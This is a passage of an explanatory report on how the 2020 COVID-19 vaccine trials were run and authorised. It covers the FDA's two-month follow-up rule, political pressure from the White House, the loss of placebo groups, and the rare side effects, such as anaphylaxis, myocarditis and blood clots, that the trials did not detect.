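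The FDA had set a much lower bar in its October guidance to manufacturers, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). The agency asked for an efficacy of at least 50 percent, with enough certainty to rule out 30 percent or less. If Pfizer's vaccine had been only 30 percent effective, about 70 of the 170 cases would have been in the vaccinated group.

The trials recorded few cases in smaller subgroups. Among Pfizer's volunteers aged 75 and over, there were five cases, all in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy was therefore 100 percent, but the uncertainty range ran from below zero to 100, so this result alone could not rule out that the vaccine didn't work in this age group. The case for vaccinating the very old first rested largely on the pattern across all ages.

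### Why the answer came so quickly

Both trials were event-driven, so the timing of the analysis depended on how many participants had fallen ill. Moderna set its target at 151 cases. If the vaccine's true efficacy was 60 percent, that many cases would give the trial a 90 percent chance of showing that efficacy was above 30 percent.

Moderna's plan also allowed two interim analyses, at about 35 and 70 percent of the target, or roughly 53 and 106 cases. Each extra analysis gives a poor vaccine another chance to pass by luck, so the interim ones had stricter thresholds. Pfizer compensated for its own interim analysis by raising the standard for the final one, which required a 98.6 percent probability that efficacy was above 30 percent. The trial put that probability at more than 99.99 percent.

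Moderna's trial already had 95 Covid-19 cases by 11 November, the data cutoff for the first interim analysis. Estimated efficacy was 94.5 percent, which met the standard for success. By the next cutoff, ten days later, there were 196 cases.

How long such a trial takes follows from a simple relationship:

time needed = cases needed ÷ (number of volunteers × rate of illness)

Moderna's main analysis had about 28,200 volunteers. Across both groups, they fell ill at a rate of about 30 per 1,000 person-years, which comes to roughly 850 cases a year. At that pace 151 cases take about 0.18 years, or a little over two months. At a tenth of the infection rate there would be 85 cases a year, and the same 151 would take nearly 1.8 years. (The sum leaves out recruitment and the weeks before counting begins.)

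Moderna's trial moved faster than the company had expected. Baden and colleagues explain that Moderna had planned for an infection rate at which 151 cases would take six months of follow-up. But the epidemic worsened across much of the country in late summer and autumn.

A company can partly make up for a low infection rate by paying for more volunteers. Pfizer planned for 30,000, then amended its protocol to take 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper from German and Austrian allergy societies. If all the volunteers had joined at once, the increase would have cut the wait for enough infections by about a third. Making up for a tenfold drop in infections would have taken ten times as many volunteers, or about 300,000 in Moderna's case, which is hardly practical.

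A worse epidemic does not speed up the evidence on safety, because a side effect that takes three months to appear takes three months however many people are catching the virus. Moderna's trial had met its efficacy standard at the first analysis, but its volunteers had not yet been followed for as long as the FDA wanted. Moderna therefore ran the second analysis, now the main published one, to meet that requirement.

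### What was still missing in December

When the FDA authorised the two vaccines, several parts of the usual testing had been shortened or were unfinished. Some of the changes below applied across the programme, and others applied only to certain companies.

| Step | Usual practice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety follow-up after the last dose | At least six months for a licence | A median of about two months |
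| Phase 1 | Usually complete before phase 3 starts | Still running when phase 3 began |
| Animal studies | Certain safety and efficacy studies finished before human trials | Not finished at the start of phase 1 in at least half the companies |
| Choice of dose | Search for the lowest effective dose | One company skipped the search |
| Placebo comparison | Kept for as long as practical | Companies offered placebo recipients the vaccine within months |

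The overlap between phases mattered less by December than it had in July. By then, more time had passed since the early volunteers' injections than since anyone's in phase 3, so the FDA asked for all the early volunteers' safety data.

The companies also did more animal testing than the gaps in it might suggest. GAO found that all six had tested their vaccines' immune effects in animals and had run "challenge" studies, in which researchers vaccinate animals and then expose them to the virus. One company said it could not run efficacy studies to the full federal laboratory standard because it lacked the resources to do so at the required level of biological containment. The FDA's guidance allowed for unfinished animal studies, but companies had to list their studies and give a completion date for any still running.

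One missing animal study did affect pregnant women deciding whether to be vaccinated. Before vaccines go to pregnant women, researchers normally test in animals for harm to fertility and to the developing young. Pfizer's results were not yet available when the FDA's outside advisers met on 10 December to consider the vaccine, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 162nd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021). FDA staff told the advisers that they had too little evidence to describe the risk in pregnancy and none that justified advising against use. The CDC then left the choice to pregnant women in the groups it had recommended for vaccination, who had to decide without the animal results or a trial that had included pregnant women.

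The company that skipped the dose search told GAO that it could look for a smaller effective dose later.

### Why two months?

The FDA's October guidance included the two-month rule, which probably ruled out authorization before that November's presidential election, as CBS News reported in *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. Krause and Gruber (2020), two officials in the FDA's vaccine office, set out most of the scientific case for it in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* before the agency's advisers discussed the rule.

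They argued mainly from experience with older vaccines, which showed that side effects doctors can plausibly link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of injection. Two months of follow-up leaves time for those reactions to appear and for doctors to examine them.

They also argued that two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. The body's first antibodies peak within about two to four weeks of vaccination, so a trial that stopped then might measure a benefit that was about to fade. This was a concern because natural immunity to coronaviruses is fairly short-lived.

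The FDA also worried about enhanced disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse. Animal studies of some earlier vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses, had raised this possibility. A trial can detect it only if some volunteers become seriously ill, so the FDA generally wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group for comparison. Pfizer's protocol also had a rule for stopping the trial if too many of the severe cases occurred in the vaccinated group. In both trials, far more severe cases occurred in the placebo group, although Baden and colleagues noted that the long-term risk was still unknown.

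A median follow-up of two months still allows nearly half the volunteers to have less. In Moderna's trial, the median on 25 November was 64 days after the second dose. Some volunteers had only just received that dose, and none had been followed for more than 97 days after it. Pfizer's longest follow-up was about 14 weeks.

Krause and Gruber accepted that one could argue for longer follow-up, since some of the vaccines used technologies that no licensed vaccine had used. The six-week pattern came from other kinds of vaccine, and nobody could be certain that mRNA vaccines would follow it. Krause and Gruber still thought two months was justified, given the long experience with other vaccines, the severity of the pandemic and the high efficacy that a vaccine would have to show.

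Other standards were stricter. The World Health Organization had proposed in a draft requiring three months of efficacy follow-up before it would consider a vaccine for emergency use. Krause and Gruber also pointed to the trials of two shingles vaccines, whose volunteers were followed for a median of 1.3 to 3.9 years. Shingles wasn't killing thousands of Americans a week, so the comparison shows what regulators prefer when they have time.

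The FDA put its approach to its outside advisers at a public meeting on 22 October. Fink (2020), in *Update from the Vaccines and Related Biologics Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting*, summarised the discussion for the agency. The advisers broadly agreed that the FDA should accept nothing less than its October standard, and several thought that even this was too low. They raised three main objections:

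- Two months was too short before giving a vaccine to millions of people, particularly one based on a new technology.
- An interim analysis would have too few cases and too much uncertainty to justify such wide use.
- The trials counted COVID-19 of any severity, so they might reveal little about the severe illness that mattered most.

Other advisers thought two months was enough, and that monitoring people after authorization was the best way to look for rare side effects and fading protection. They were right about rare side effects, which a trial of this size will often miss however long it runs. Their argument is less convincing for common problems that develop slowly, because a trial with a placebo group could have caught those before the public got the vaccine.

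By December, the objection to interim results mostly no longer applied. Pfizer's trial had recorded 170 cases and Moderna's 196, and efficacy was so high that a few more cases either way would hardly have mattered.

FDA officials replied that severe cases are less common, so a trial built around them would take longer and could delay a useful vaccine. At the December meeting they added that they knew of no vaccine that worked against mild disease but failed against severe disease. Pfizer's trial had only ten severe cases, however, and some advisers remained uneasy. A few weeks later, Moderna's trial provided much stronger evidence of protection against severe disease, with all 30 severe cases in the placebo group.

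Although the complaint about time was still unanswered, the advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of Pfizer's vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Some had reservations about including 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom there was little data.

### Losing the placebo groups

The FDA responded to the short follow-up by saying that the trials would continue. Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, told the December meeting that authorization depended on further evaluation, which would include monitoring vaccinated people and keeping a blinded placebo comparison for as long as feasible. Both companies had planned to follow their volunteers for two years.

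But the trials' success made the placebo comparison hard to maintain, because once a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy was available, every placebo recipient had a strong reason to want it. The Associated Press' *US experts convene to decide whether to OK Pfizer vaccine* (2020) reported that Pfizer and BioNTech felt an "ethical responsibility" to offer it to their approximately 22,000 placebo recipients. As a compromise, the companies proposed to do this gradually, so that a 70-year-old would get the vaccine before a healthy 30-year-old.

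The FDA, by contrast, did not regard authorization as a reason in itself to end blinded follow-up or to vaccinate everyone in the placebo group. Krause and Gruber had warned that doing so immediately could jeopardise a vaccine's eventual approval. They also pointed out that trials of other, possibly better, vaccines needed placebo groups. But volunteers are free to leave a trial at any time, and the agency could not make them stay.

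Pfizer told the advisers that its study could lose 20 percent of its placebo-controlled follow-up and still have enough statistical power. The advisers also worried about who would leave. If people dropped out of the placebo group as they became eligible for vaccination, those who remained would increasingly be the young and the less exposed. Comparing them with the vaccinated group would then mix the effect of the vaccine with differences between the people, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

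Dean Follmann of the National Institutes of Health had proposed a blinded crossover to preserve part of the evidence. In this design, everyone returns for another course of injections. Those who first had the placebo get the vaccine, those who first had the vaccine get the placebo, and nobody learns the order. By the end everyone has had the vaccine, but half had it months earlier. If the early group then falls ill more often than the late group, protection is fading.

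This would have preserved a fair test of how long protection lasts. Like any design that vaccinates everyone, it would have left no unvaccinated group for judging long-term side effects. Pfizer had considered the idea but said it would be difficult to organise, with new consent forms and extra visits for tens of thousands of people.

Moderna also gave up its placebo group in stages. El Sahly and Baden (2021) report that the company amended its protocol after authorization to add an open-label phase, in which volunteers knew what they had received and placebo recipients could ask for the vaccine. The blinded phase still provided a median follow-up of 5.3 months in data up to 26 March 2021, with 55 cases in the vaccinated group and 744 in the placebo group. Efficacy was 93.2 percent, close to the December figure.

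So the trial came close to the usual six months of blinded follow-up, but most of that follow-up took place after millions of people had been vaccinated. Researchers permanently lost the randomised comparison for the rest of the planned two years. They could still follow volunteers and study the public, but people who choose to stay unvaccinated differ from those who get vaccinated in ways that statistical methods can only partly correct for.

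### How accurate is "without shortcutting"?

The claim is accurate for efficacy. The companies randomised tens of thousands of people, kept the placebo and the blinding until they had a result, and met standards they had set beforehand. The results came quickly because the trials were large and the epidemic was severe, and nobody lowered the required number of cases to finish sooner.

The trials were also unusually large. To judge a new vaccine's safety, the FDA normally expects studies with at least 3,000 vaccinated people. Moderna vaccinated about 15,000 and Pfizer about 21,700. This made it easier to spot uncommon reactions in the first weeks, but it could not make up for the short follow-up. A trial that follows people for two months cannot detect a problem that begins in the fifth month, however many people it includes.

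The claim is wrong about the length of follow-up. The FDA accepted about a third of the follow-up it normally requires for a licence, for products that it expected millions of healthy people to take. Companies also postponed some animal work, and the placebo comparison ended early. GAO's conclusion that development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations" is fair about the sequence of steps but somewhat understates how much follow-up was shortened.

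Requiring less follow-up can still be the right decision. Waiting for a median of six months would probably have delayed authorization until about April 2021, after a winter in which COVID-19 killed many thousands of Americans every week. The FDA published its lower, two-month standard before it had either company's results, gave reasons that outsiders could challenge, and made further monitoring a condition of authorization. Its reasons were good largely because regulators had decades of records showing when vaccine side effects tend to begin. Without those records, the FDA would have had little basis for choosing two months over one or six.

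## What kept political pressure from cutting the trials short?

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. The FDA's two-month rule made that nearly impossible, so the White House delayed its publication for about two weeks. The FDA eventually published the rule, and nobody cut the phase 3 trials short. Several safeguards helped the FDA overcome the White House's resistance. The timing also helped, because Pfizer had no result until 9 November.

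Earlier in 2020, the FDA had authorised two COVID-19 treatments on thin evidence while the president was promoting them. Comparing those decisions with its later decision on Pfizer's vaccine suggests which safeguards mattered.

### The standard set in June

In June 2020, a month before the programme's first phase 3 trials began, the FDA told companies that a vaccine would have to show at least 50 percent efficacy. FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper from that October, reprints the June guidance in full. The same minimum applied if a company analysed its data early, and the FDA repeated it in October. The FDA also asked for blinded, placebo-controlled trials with halting rules written in advance, and it recommended an independent monitoring board.

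The June guidance left little room for a very early emergency authorization. The FDA explained that authorizing a vaccine before the large trials were complete could make it harder to find out whether the vaccine worked. But the guidance set no minimum follow-up period for an emergency authorization. The October guidance added one, and the White House objected to it.

FDA guidance is not legally binding on companies or the agency, so a commissioner could lawfully have authorised a vaccine on much weaker evidence, under the lower legal standard for emergency use. Publishing a higher standard made that harder, because anyone could compare the decision with it.

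### Two weeks at the White House

The Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published the fullest account of the dispute in August 2022. The account is partisan, but it is based on emails, text messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner in 2020. Hahn said the agency had settled on two months that summer and had informally told the companies while they were designing their trials.

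The FDA sent its draft for clearance on 21 September (Zimmer and Weiland, 2020, in *The New York Times*, give the same date). Hahn's chief of staff expected a quick look and a release two days later. Instead, officials in the health secretary's office questioned the timeline and its scientific basis, and Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, objected to the two months. Hahn refused to change the text. He argued that its content should stay a scientific matter, and that any changes "would be obviously reported and would further reduce vaccine confidence."

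The disagreement became public on 23 September. Hahn told a Senate committee, "I will fight for science," according to Endpoints News' *'Extremely political'*. A few hours later Trump told reporters that the White House "may or may not" approve the guidance, and that the guidance sounded like a political move. On 29 September Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccine regulation, wrote to Hahn that the uncertainty was causing more problems than either decision would.

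The FDA then published the two-month rule in a briefing paper it had to prepare for its outside advisers, who were due to meet on 22 October. An appendix summarising the advice companies had already received included the rule in the same words as the blocked guidance. The FDA put the paper online on 6 October. Hahn warned the White House that it was coming but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved, and the FDA issued it within hours of the briefing paper, as RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reported. Trump called it "another political hit job."

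Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the White House had blocked the guidance. On 5 October, an unnamed senior official confirmed the block and said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *White House blocks updated FDA guidelines on vaccine approval*. The next day, two other unnamed officials said the guidance had simply gone through review, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). The emails fit the first account much better. An ordinary review is unlikely to have finished on the same day that the agency published the disputed text without permission.

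The companies already knew about the two-month standard, so the delay did not change what they planned to submit, but it did keep the public from seeing the standard. An agency can quietly relax a standard it has shared only in private. That would have been far more difficult after the standard became public on 6 October.

### Who could refuse

The FDA's power to refuse authorisation was the most basic protection. The programme could buy doses, build factories and have trucks waiting, but it could not lawfully distribute a vaccine to the public until the FDA authorised it.

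The FDA's hold on that power was not secure, because the statute gives it to the health secretary, who delegates it to the agency and can override its decisions. In August 2020, Senator Ron Johnson told two White House aides that Meadows would ask the secretary, Alex Azar, for "whatever approval HHS can issue" for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Johnson added that almost nobody else in the administration wanted anything to do with the drug, and no approval followed. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee that the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department, because others could reverse the agency's scientific decisions.

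It also mattered that Marks was at the FDA rather than in Operation Warp Speed. He helped invent the programme and joined it in May 2020, but left within days. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA official quickly left Operation Warp Speed*, FDA staff heard that the programme already had enough experts, but a source told Politico that he "left in disgust" after clashing with Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, over which vaccines to favour. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA's vaccine head quits Operation Warp Speed days after joining* reports that he told colleagues he did not want to feel part of a political team.

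Citeline's *Woodcock, Marks Recusals From COVID-19 Product Reviews 'Protect FDA's Reputation'* describes how Marks and Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, had to stay out of the agency's COVID-19 product reviews while they were helping to lead the programme. This kept the two jobs apart, but it would have left the FDA without its most senior vaccine regulator in the autumn. Marks solved that problem by leaving the programme, and he could then defend the two-month rule without also being responsible for the programme's deadline. The separation was imperfect, since he was now judging the products of a programme he had designed, and it came about largely because one official changed his mind.

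The companies also had a veto, because each decided when to apply. On 8 September the chief executives of nine of them, including every developer of the programme's six main candidates, signed a joint pledge. They promised to apply only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators "such as FDA" (Merck, *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science*, 2020).

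The companies' pledge ruled out an application based on early trials alone. It did not protect against a weaker FDA standard, because the companies had promised to meet whatever the regulators required and named no efficacy figure or length of follow-up. The pledge and the FDA's published guidance therefore depended on each other. Once the two-month follow-up rule was public, a company that applied early would have been visibly breaking its word.

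The FDA also promised in its October guidance to hold a public meeting of its advisers before authorising any vaccine, and to post the meeting papers at least two business days ahead. When the advisers met on 22 October, they did not consider any particular product. BioCentury's *Advice now, consent later, on COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) judged that the meeting's main purpose was to reassure the public that career staff would make the decisions.

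The advisory committee's meeting also strengthened the FDA's position. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020) record that many advisers wanted more than two months of follow-up and none wanted less. Two weeks earlier, the White House had argued that the two-month rule was unnecessary. The committee could only advise, but Ouellette, Price and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the FDA usually follows its advice, and thought the agency was especially likely to do so while trying to show its independence. They also noted that, for any early use, there was an apparent preference for expanded access, a more limited way of supplying unlicensed products, over emergency authorization.

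### Two trials stop

Monitoring boards also protected the trials, though less visibly. Because the trials were blinded, neither the White House nor company executives could see how a vaccine was doing, so they couldn't leak a promising trend or demand action on it. The boards had access to the results as they came in and also reviewed serious illnesses. Two of the programme's phase 3 trials paused for such reviews that autumn.

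| | AstraZeneca | Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A British volunteer had symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord | A volunteer had an unexplained serious illness |
| Stopped | 6 September 2020 | 12 October 2020 |
| Cleared to resume in the United States | 23 October, after nearly seven weeks | 23 October, after 11 days |
| Finding | Too little evidence to say that the vaccine was the cause | No clear cause, and no evidence that the vaccine was responsible |

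Law360's *Big Pharma CEOs Vow No Shortcuts On COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported that news of AstraZeneca's pause came hours after its chief executive had signed the pledge. British regulators let the trial in Britain restart on 12 September. The FDA kept the American trial on hold for almost six weeks longer, throughout the dispute over the guidance. The US government had promised up to $1.2 billion for the vaccine. The American trial was only a week old when it stopped, and its results did not arrive until March 2021. The FDA never authorised the vaccine.

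Johnson & Johnson paused its own trial and sent a volunteer's case to its independent board. The volunteer, a young man who had received the vaccine, turned out to have had a blood clot in the veins of his brain. Reviewers could not tell much from one case in a trial of tens of thousands, so the trial went on. A few months later, in April 2021, the government paused use of the vaccine because of the same rare kind of clot.

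The pauses are good evidence that companies and regulators were able and willing to stop a heavily funded trial in the weeks before an election. They are weaker evidence about whether Pfizer's trial would have been stopped, since it never had to be. Pfizer was the only company with a realistic chance of a result by 3 November, so a seven-week hold on its trial would have been a much harder test.

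### Where pressure got results

The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients on 28 March 2020. Trump had called it a possible "game changer" and had cited a French study of only 36 patients. Within weeks, evidence emerged that the drug did not help and could disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA issued a warning on 24 April and revoked the authorization on 15 June.

Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, then argued repeatedly with Hahn about restoring hydroxychloroquine's authorization, and Hahn later called some of the pressure inappropriate. Navarro's volunteer medical adviser, Steven Hatfill, drafted a new application for a Detroit hospital system to submit and told his contact there never to mention his name together with the White House. The FDA turned the application down in August. The agency had therefore authorized the drug, as the president wanted, when there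 was almost no good evidence either way, but refused to do so again after trials had produced evidence against it. The Select Subcommittee's emails are far better evidence of the campaign to restore the authorization than of what caused the original decision.

Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered from Covid-19, is a more troubling case. The FDA had planned to authorise it in mid-August, but Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health, and others thought the evidence was too weak. Trump reportedly wanted the authorisation by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened the following Monday. On Saturday he accused the FDA on Twitter of stalling until after the election, and the agency authorised plasma the next day.

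The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that Trump dictated the decision. Marks had asked for a further analysis of plasma samples and had said on the Friday that he expected it by Sunday. Some FDA officials had also favoured authorization for weeks. The pressure clearly led officials to present a tentative decision as a triumph. At a hurried press conference, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients.

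The real figure was the relative difference in deaths between patients who got plasma rich in antibodies and patients who got weaker plasma. If, for example, 14 of every 100 patients die after weak plasma and 9 of every 100 die after strong plasma, deaths are about 35 percent lower (5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36), but only five more people in 100 survive. Because everyone received plasma, the comparison cannot show whether plasma is better than nothing. Hahn apologised the next day, but Trump and Azar, who had made similar claims, did not.

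| | Hydroxychloroquine | Convalescent plasma | Pfizer's vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applied | A federal agency | The health department | The company |
| Main evidence | Laboratory work and reports on small numbers of patients | Strong plasma against weak, with no untreated group | A randomised, blinded trial of 43,548 people |
| Efficacy bar published beforehand | No | No | Yes |
| Public advisory meeting first | No | No | Yes |
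| What happened next | Revoked after 11 weeks | Narrowed in February 2021 | Full licence in August 2021 |

Pressure on the FDA continued in December, after Pfizer applied. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office that day. On the evening of 10 December, after the advisers voted for authorisation, Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead. Early the next morning, Trump tweeted that Hahn should "get the dam vaccines out NOW." Meadows then phoned Hahn and, by Hahn's account, began a remark that he didn't finish and that Hahn thought might be about his job. News reports said Meadows had demanded Hahn's resignation if the vaccine was not authorised by the end of the day. The FDA authorised it that day.

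This pressure was crude and may have brought the paperwork forward by some hours, but it came too late to affect the evidence. The trial had met its target, the two months had passed, and the FDA had already made its decision.

### The licence and the boosters

Joe Biden's administration had its own disputes with the FDA's vaccine staff in 2021. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine a full licence on 23 August, about three months after the company finished applying and well before the agency's target date of January 2022. The agency did not convene its advisers first. The next day the Defense Department ordered service members to be vaccinated.

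House Republicans later investigated whether officials had hurried the licence to make such mandates possible. The press release for one hearing, relayed by apdillon in *COVID subcommitte examining "undue interference" by USDA on vaccine approval*, refers to documents in which scientists had warned Marks and others. This is one party's charge against the other's administration, much like the 2022 report on Trump's. But the evidence behind the licence was far stronger than it had been in December. Many volunteers had been followed for about six months, and some 200 million doses had been given in the United States.

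Much of the dispute over boosters took place in public. On 18 August, Biden's senior health officials announced a plan to offer third doses to all adults from 20 September, subject to a review that the FDA had not yet finished. The agency then had to either agree or embarrass the government. On 31 August it said that Marion Gruber, the director of its vaccine office, and Philip Krause, her deputy, would leave that autumn. News reports linked their departures to frustration over the booster plan. Two weeks later, both signed an article in *The Lancet* arguing that the evidence did not yet justify boosters for the general population.

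They were the same two officials who had defended the two-month rule in print in October 2020. The public meeting again slowed things down. On 17 September the advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously backed them for people over 65 and others at high risk. They also agreed to include health workers and others whose jobs exposed them to the virus. The FDA's authorization five days later closely followed that advice. But in November the agency opened boosters to all adults without asking the committee again. The White House got its policy two months late, and the FDA lost two of its most experienced vaccine regulators.

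### Which explanation fits best?

Legal authority cannot explain the difference between the vaccines and the treatments, because the FDA had the same power over all of them. The power was necessary, since the White House could have gone ahead without it, but its strength depends on the officials who hold it, and they can lose their jobs. In March 2025, under a new health secretary who had long been sceptical of vaccines, Marks had to choose between resigning and being fired, according to CIDRAP's *Ouster of top FDA vaccine official prompts concern from lawmakers, scientists*.

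Professional norms explain more. Regulators are stricter about products for healthy people, and The Pantagraph's *White House blocks FDA guidelines* quoted Marks as saying that the safety record of a vaccine for millions "has to be incredibly clean." FDAnews' *Lawmakers lash out at White House over Hahn testimony on COVID-19* reported that Hahn said he would resign before agreeing to an approval without scientific support. In early September, senior FDA staff were discussing a public statement of their own, which KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* noted would break with civil servants' usual reticence. But these norms did not stop Marks's own centre from authorising plasma or Hahn from misdescribing the data on live television, apparently because the evidence was ambiguous enough to allow a favourable reading.

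The companies' concern for their reputations probably did more to protect the trials than people usually recognize. The government was both applicant and judge for the two treatments, but the vaccine applicants were private companies that held the data and had other products to sell. Federal law largely protected the makers from lawsuits over COVID-19 vaccines, so fear of being sued was probably not the main reason for their caution. Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge* linked the pledge to a new poll showing public distrust.

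That distrust may have been the main reason the other safeguards worked. An authorised vaccine helps a president little if people won't take it, and polls that autumn showed confidence falling. The public had also just watched the plasma episode. Hahn used this distrust against the White House when he warned that the press would find out about any changes to the guidance. In its slides on the October meeting, the FDA (2020) likewise argued that wide use of a vaccine had to rest on adequate data and open communication. The FDA's earlier mistakes may have protected the vaccine trials by making everyone watch more closely.

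Luck also played a part. BioSpace's *White House Blocks FDA's New Proposed COVID-19 Vaccine Guidelines* reported in October that Pfizer's data might arrive that month. The two-month rule was so important because, by a simple estimate, Pfizer could not have met it until after the election on 3 November. Pfizer began injections on 27 July and had about 30,000 volunteers by the third week of September, according to TribLive. At a steady pace, the 15,000th would have joined around 22 August and had the second dose around 12 September, so half of the group would have reached two months only around 12 November.

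Without the rule, Pfizer might have had grounds for applying sooner. It originally planned to first analyze the data after 32 Covid cases, and would have counted the vaccine a success if no more than six were in the vaccinated group. At 95 percent efficacy, one or two would be expected there. Pfizer dropped that analysis after talks with the FDA. By the time it first looked at the data, there were 94 cases, so the count had quite possibly passed 32 before the election.

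The FDA never had to tell a president with a promising result in late October to wait, which would have been the hardest test of the safeguards. It also never had to reject a vaccine that the public was expecting, because the first two to finish their trials were about 95 percent effective. It did have to insist on several more weeks of follow-up, and it managed that with a published standard, companies that had promised to respect it, and a public already suspicious of haste. If Pfizer's vaccine had been 45 percent effective, the FDA would have had to reject it to keep to its 50 percent minimum, while thousands of people were dying each week and millions of doses had already been made.

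## Which safety problems did the trials not catch?

The mRNA vaccines easily passed their phase 3 trials, but within about six months of authorization, doctors and regulators had linked them to two rare harms: severe allergic reactions and inflammation of the heart. They had also linked the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which the FDA authorized in February 2021, to an unusual kind of blood clot. The trials missed these harms mainly because they enrolled too few people.

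### How rare a harm can a trial detect?

Suppose a vaccine harms a fraction *p* of the people who receive it, and a trial vaccinates *n* people. The chance that nobody in the trial suffers the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

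p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Pfizer vaccinated about 21,700 volunteers in its trial. If none of them had a particular side effect, the trial could rule out only rates higher than about 1 in 7,200 (3 ÷ 21,700, a calculation known as the rule of three). A harm that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not appear in the trial, yet it would affect 2,000 people if 200 million took the vaccine.

The rule also applies to each group within a trial. In May 2021 the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 after a trial in which 1,131 of them received it. If none of those children had a given side effect, the trial could rule out only rates above about 1 in 380 for that age group.

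Even these limits are optimistic for illnesses that also occur without a vaccine. One case of heart inflammation among thousands of volunteers might be a coincidence. To show that the vaccine caused the illness, researchers need enough cases to see a clear difference between the vaccine and placebo groups, which can take a much larger trial.

### Severe allergic reactions

On 8 December 2020, the first day of Britain's vaccination campaign, two health workers with a history of serious allergies reacted to Pfizer's vaccine with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airways. The link to the vaccine was easy to see because anaphylaxis usually begins within minutes. Pfizer's trial was even less likely to find the problem than its size suggests, because it had excluded people who had previously reacted severely to a vaccine.

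The CDC first counted 21 cases of anaphylaxis in about 1.9 million Pfizer doses, or 11 per million. With more data, the estimate settled at about five per million for both mRNA vaccines. Clinics can treat anaphylaxis with adrenaline if the patient is still there, so the CDC advised them to observe everyone for 15 minutes after vaccination, and people with a relevant history for 30.

### Heart inflammation in young men

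Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to recognise because it has other causes and begins after the patient has gone home. In the first half of 2021, doctors in Israel described six cases, all in men, with a median age of 23. The US military found 23 cases in 2.8 million doses, more than it expected among male service members after a second dose. Israel's health ministry also estimated that myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart's lining) had affected between one in 3,000 and one in 6,000 vaccinated men aged 16 to 24, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*. The FDA added a warning in June 2021.

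The main American source was the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which anyone can send a report. By 11 June 2021, it had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis after about 296 million mRNA doses. *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?* cautions that a report does not mean that the vaccine caused the illness. Reviewers have to check each report, and most reports concern something minor. *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults* states that officials processed 39,286 reports about mRNA boosters, 92 percent of them not serious, and confirmed 37 cases of myocarditis.

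VAERS is good at flagging possible safety problems but poor at measuring risk, because people fail to report some cases and it has no unvaccinated group for comparison. To measure risk, researchers use linked medical records, such as the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects the vaccination records and diagnoses of millions of patients in several large health systems. They can also use insurance claims.

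The risk depends heavily on age, sex and dose. In the early American reports, the highest rate was in boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose, at 10.6 cases per 100,000 doses (about 1 in 9,400), according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. For men aged 18 to 24, the rate was about half that.

The current American label gives lower figures, based on insurance claims for the 2023–24 vaccines. It lists the rate of myocarditis or pericarditis as about 27 per million doses in males aged 12 to 24 and eight per million in everyone aged six months to 64 years. The FDA had first asked for a figure of 38 per million in males aged 16 to 25, according to *FDA finalizes myocarditis label updates for COVID vaccines* in Becker's Hospital Review. The newer rates are the better guide for someone considering a vaccine now, but the early ones are more relevant to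 what the trials missed because they describe the two-dose course that the trials tested.

Most patients recovered quickly. Among those under 30, about 96 percent went to hospital, and 87 percent had no symptoms when they left. But The Medical Letter reports that abnormal heart scans were still common about five months after vaccination, and that nobody knows how much they matter.

In mid-2021, the benefits of vaccinating young men still outweighed the risks. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* cites an estimate of 41 myocarditis cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. Vaccinating a million of them would have prevented about 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. That comparison depends on how widely the virus is spreading and how many people are already immune, so it may not hold for a healthy 17-year-old in 2026.

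### The April 2021 pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended that clinics stop giving the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. VAERS had received six reports of patients with clots in the veins of the brain and low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died. Clinics had given about 6.8 million doses by then.

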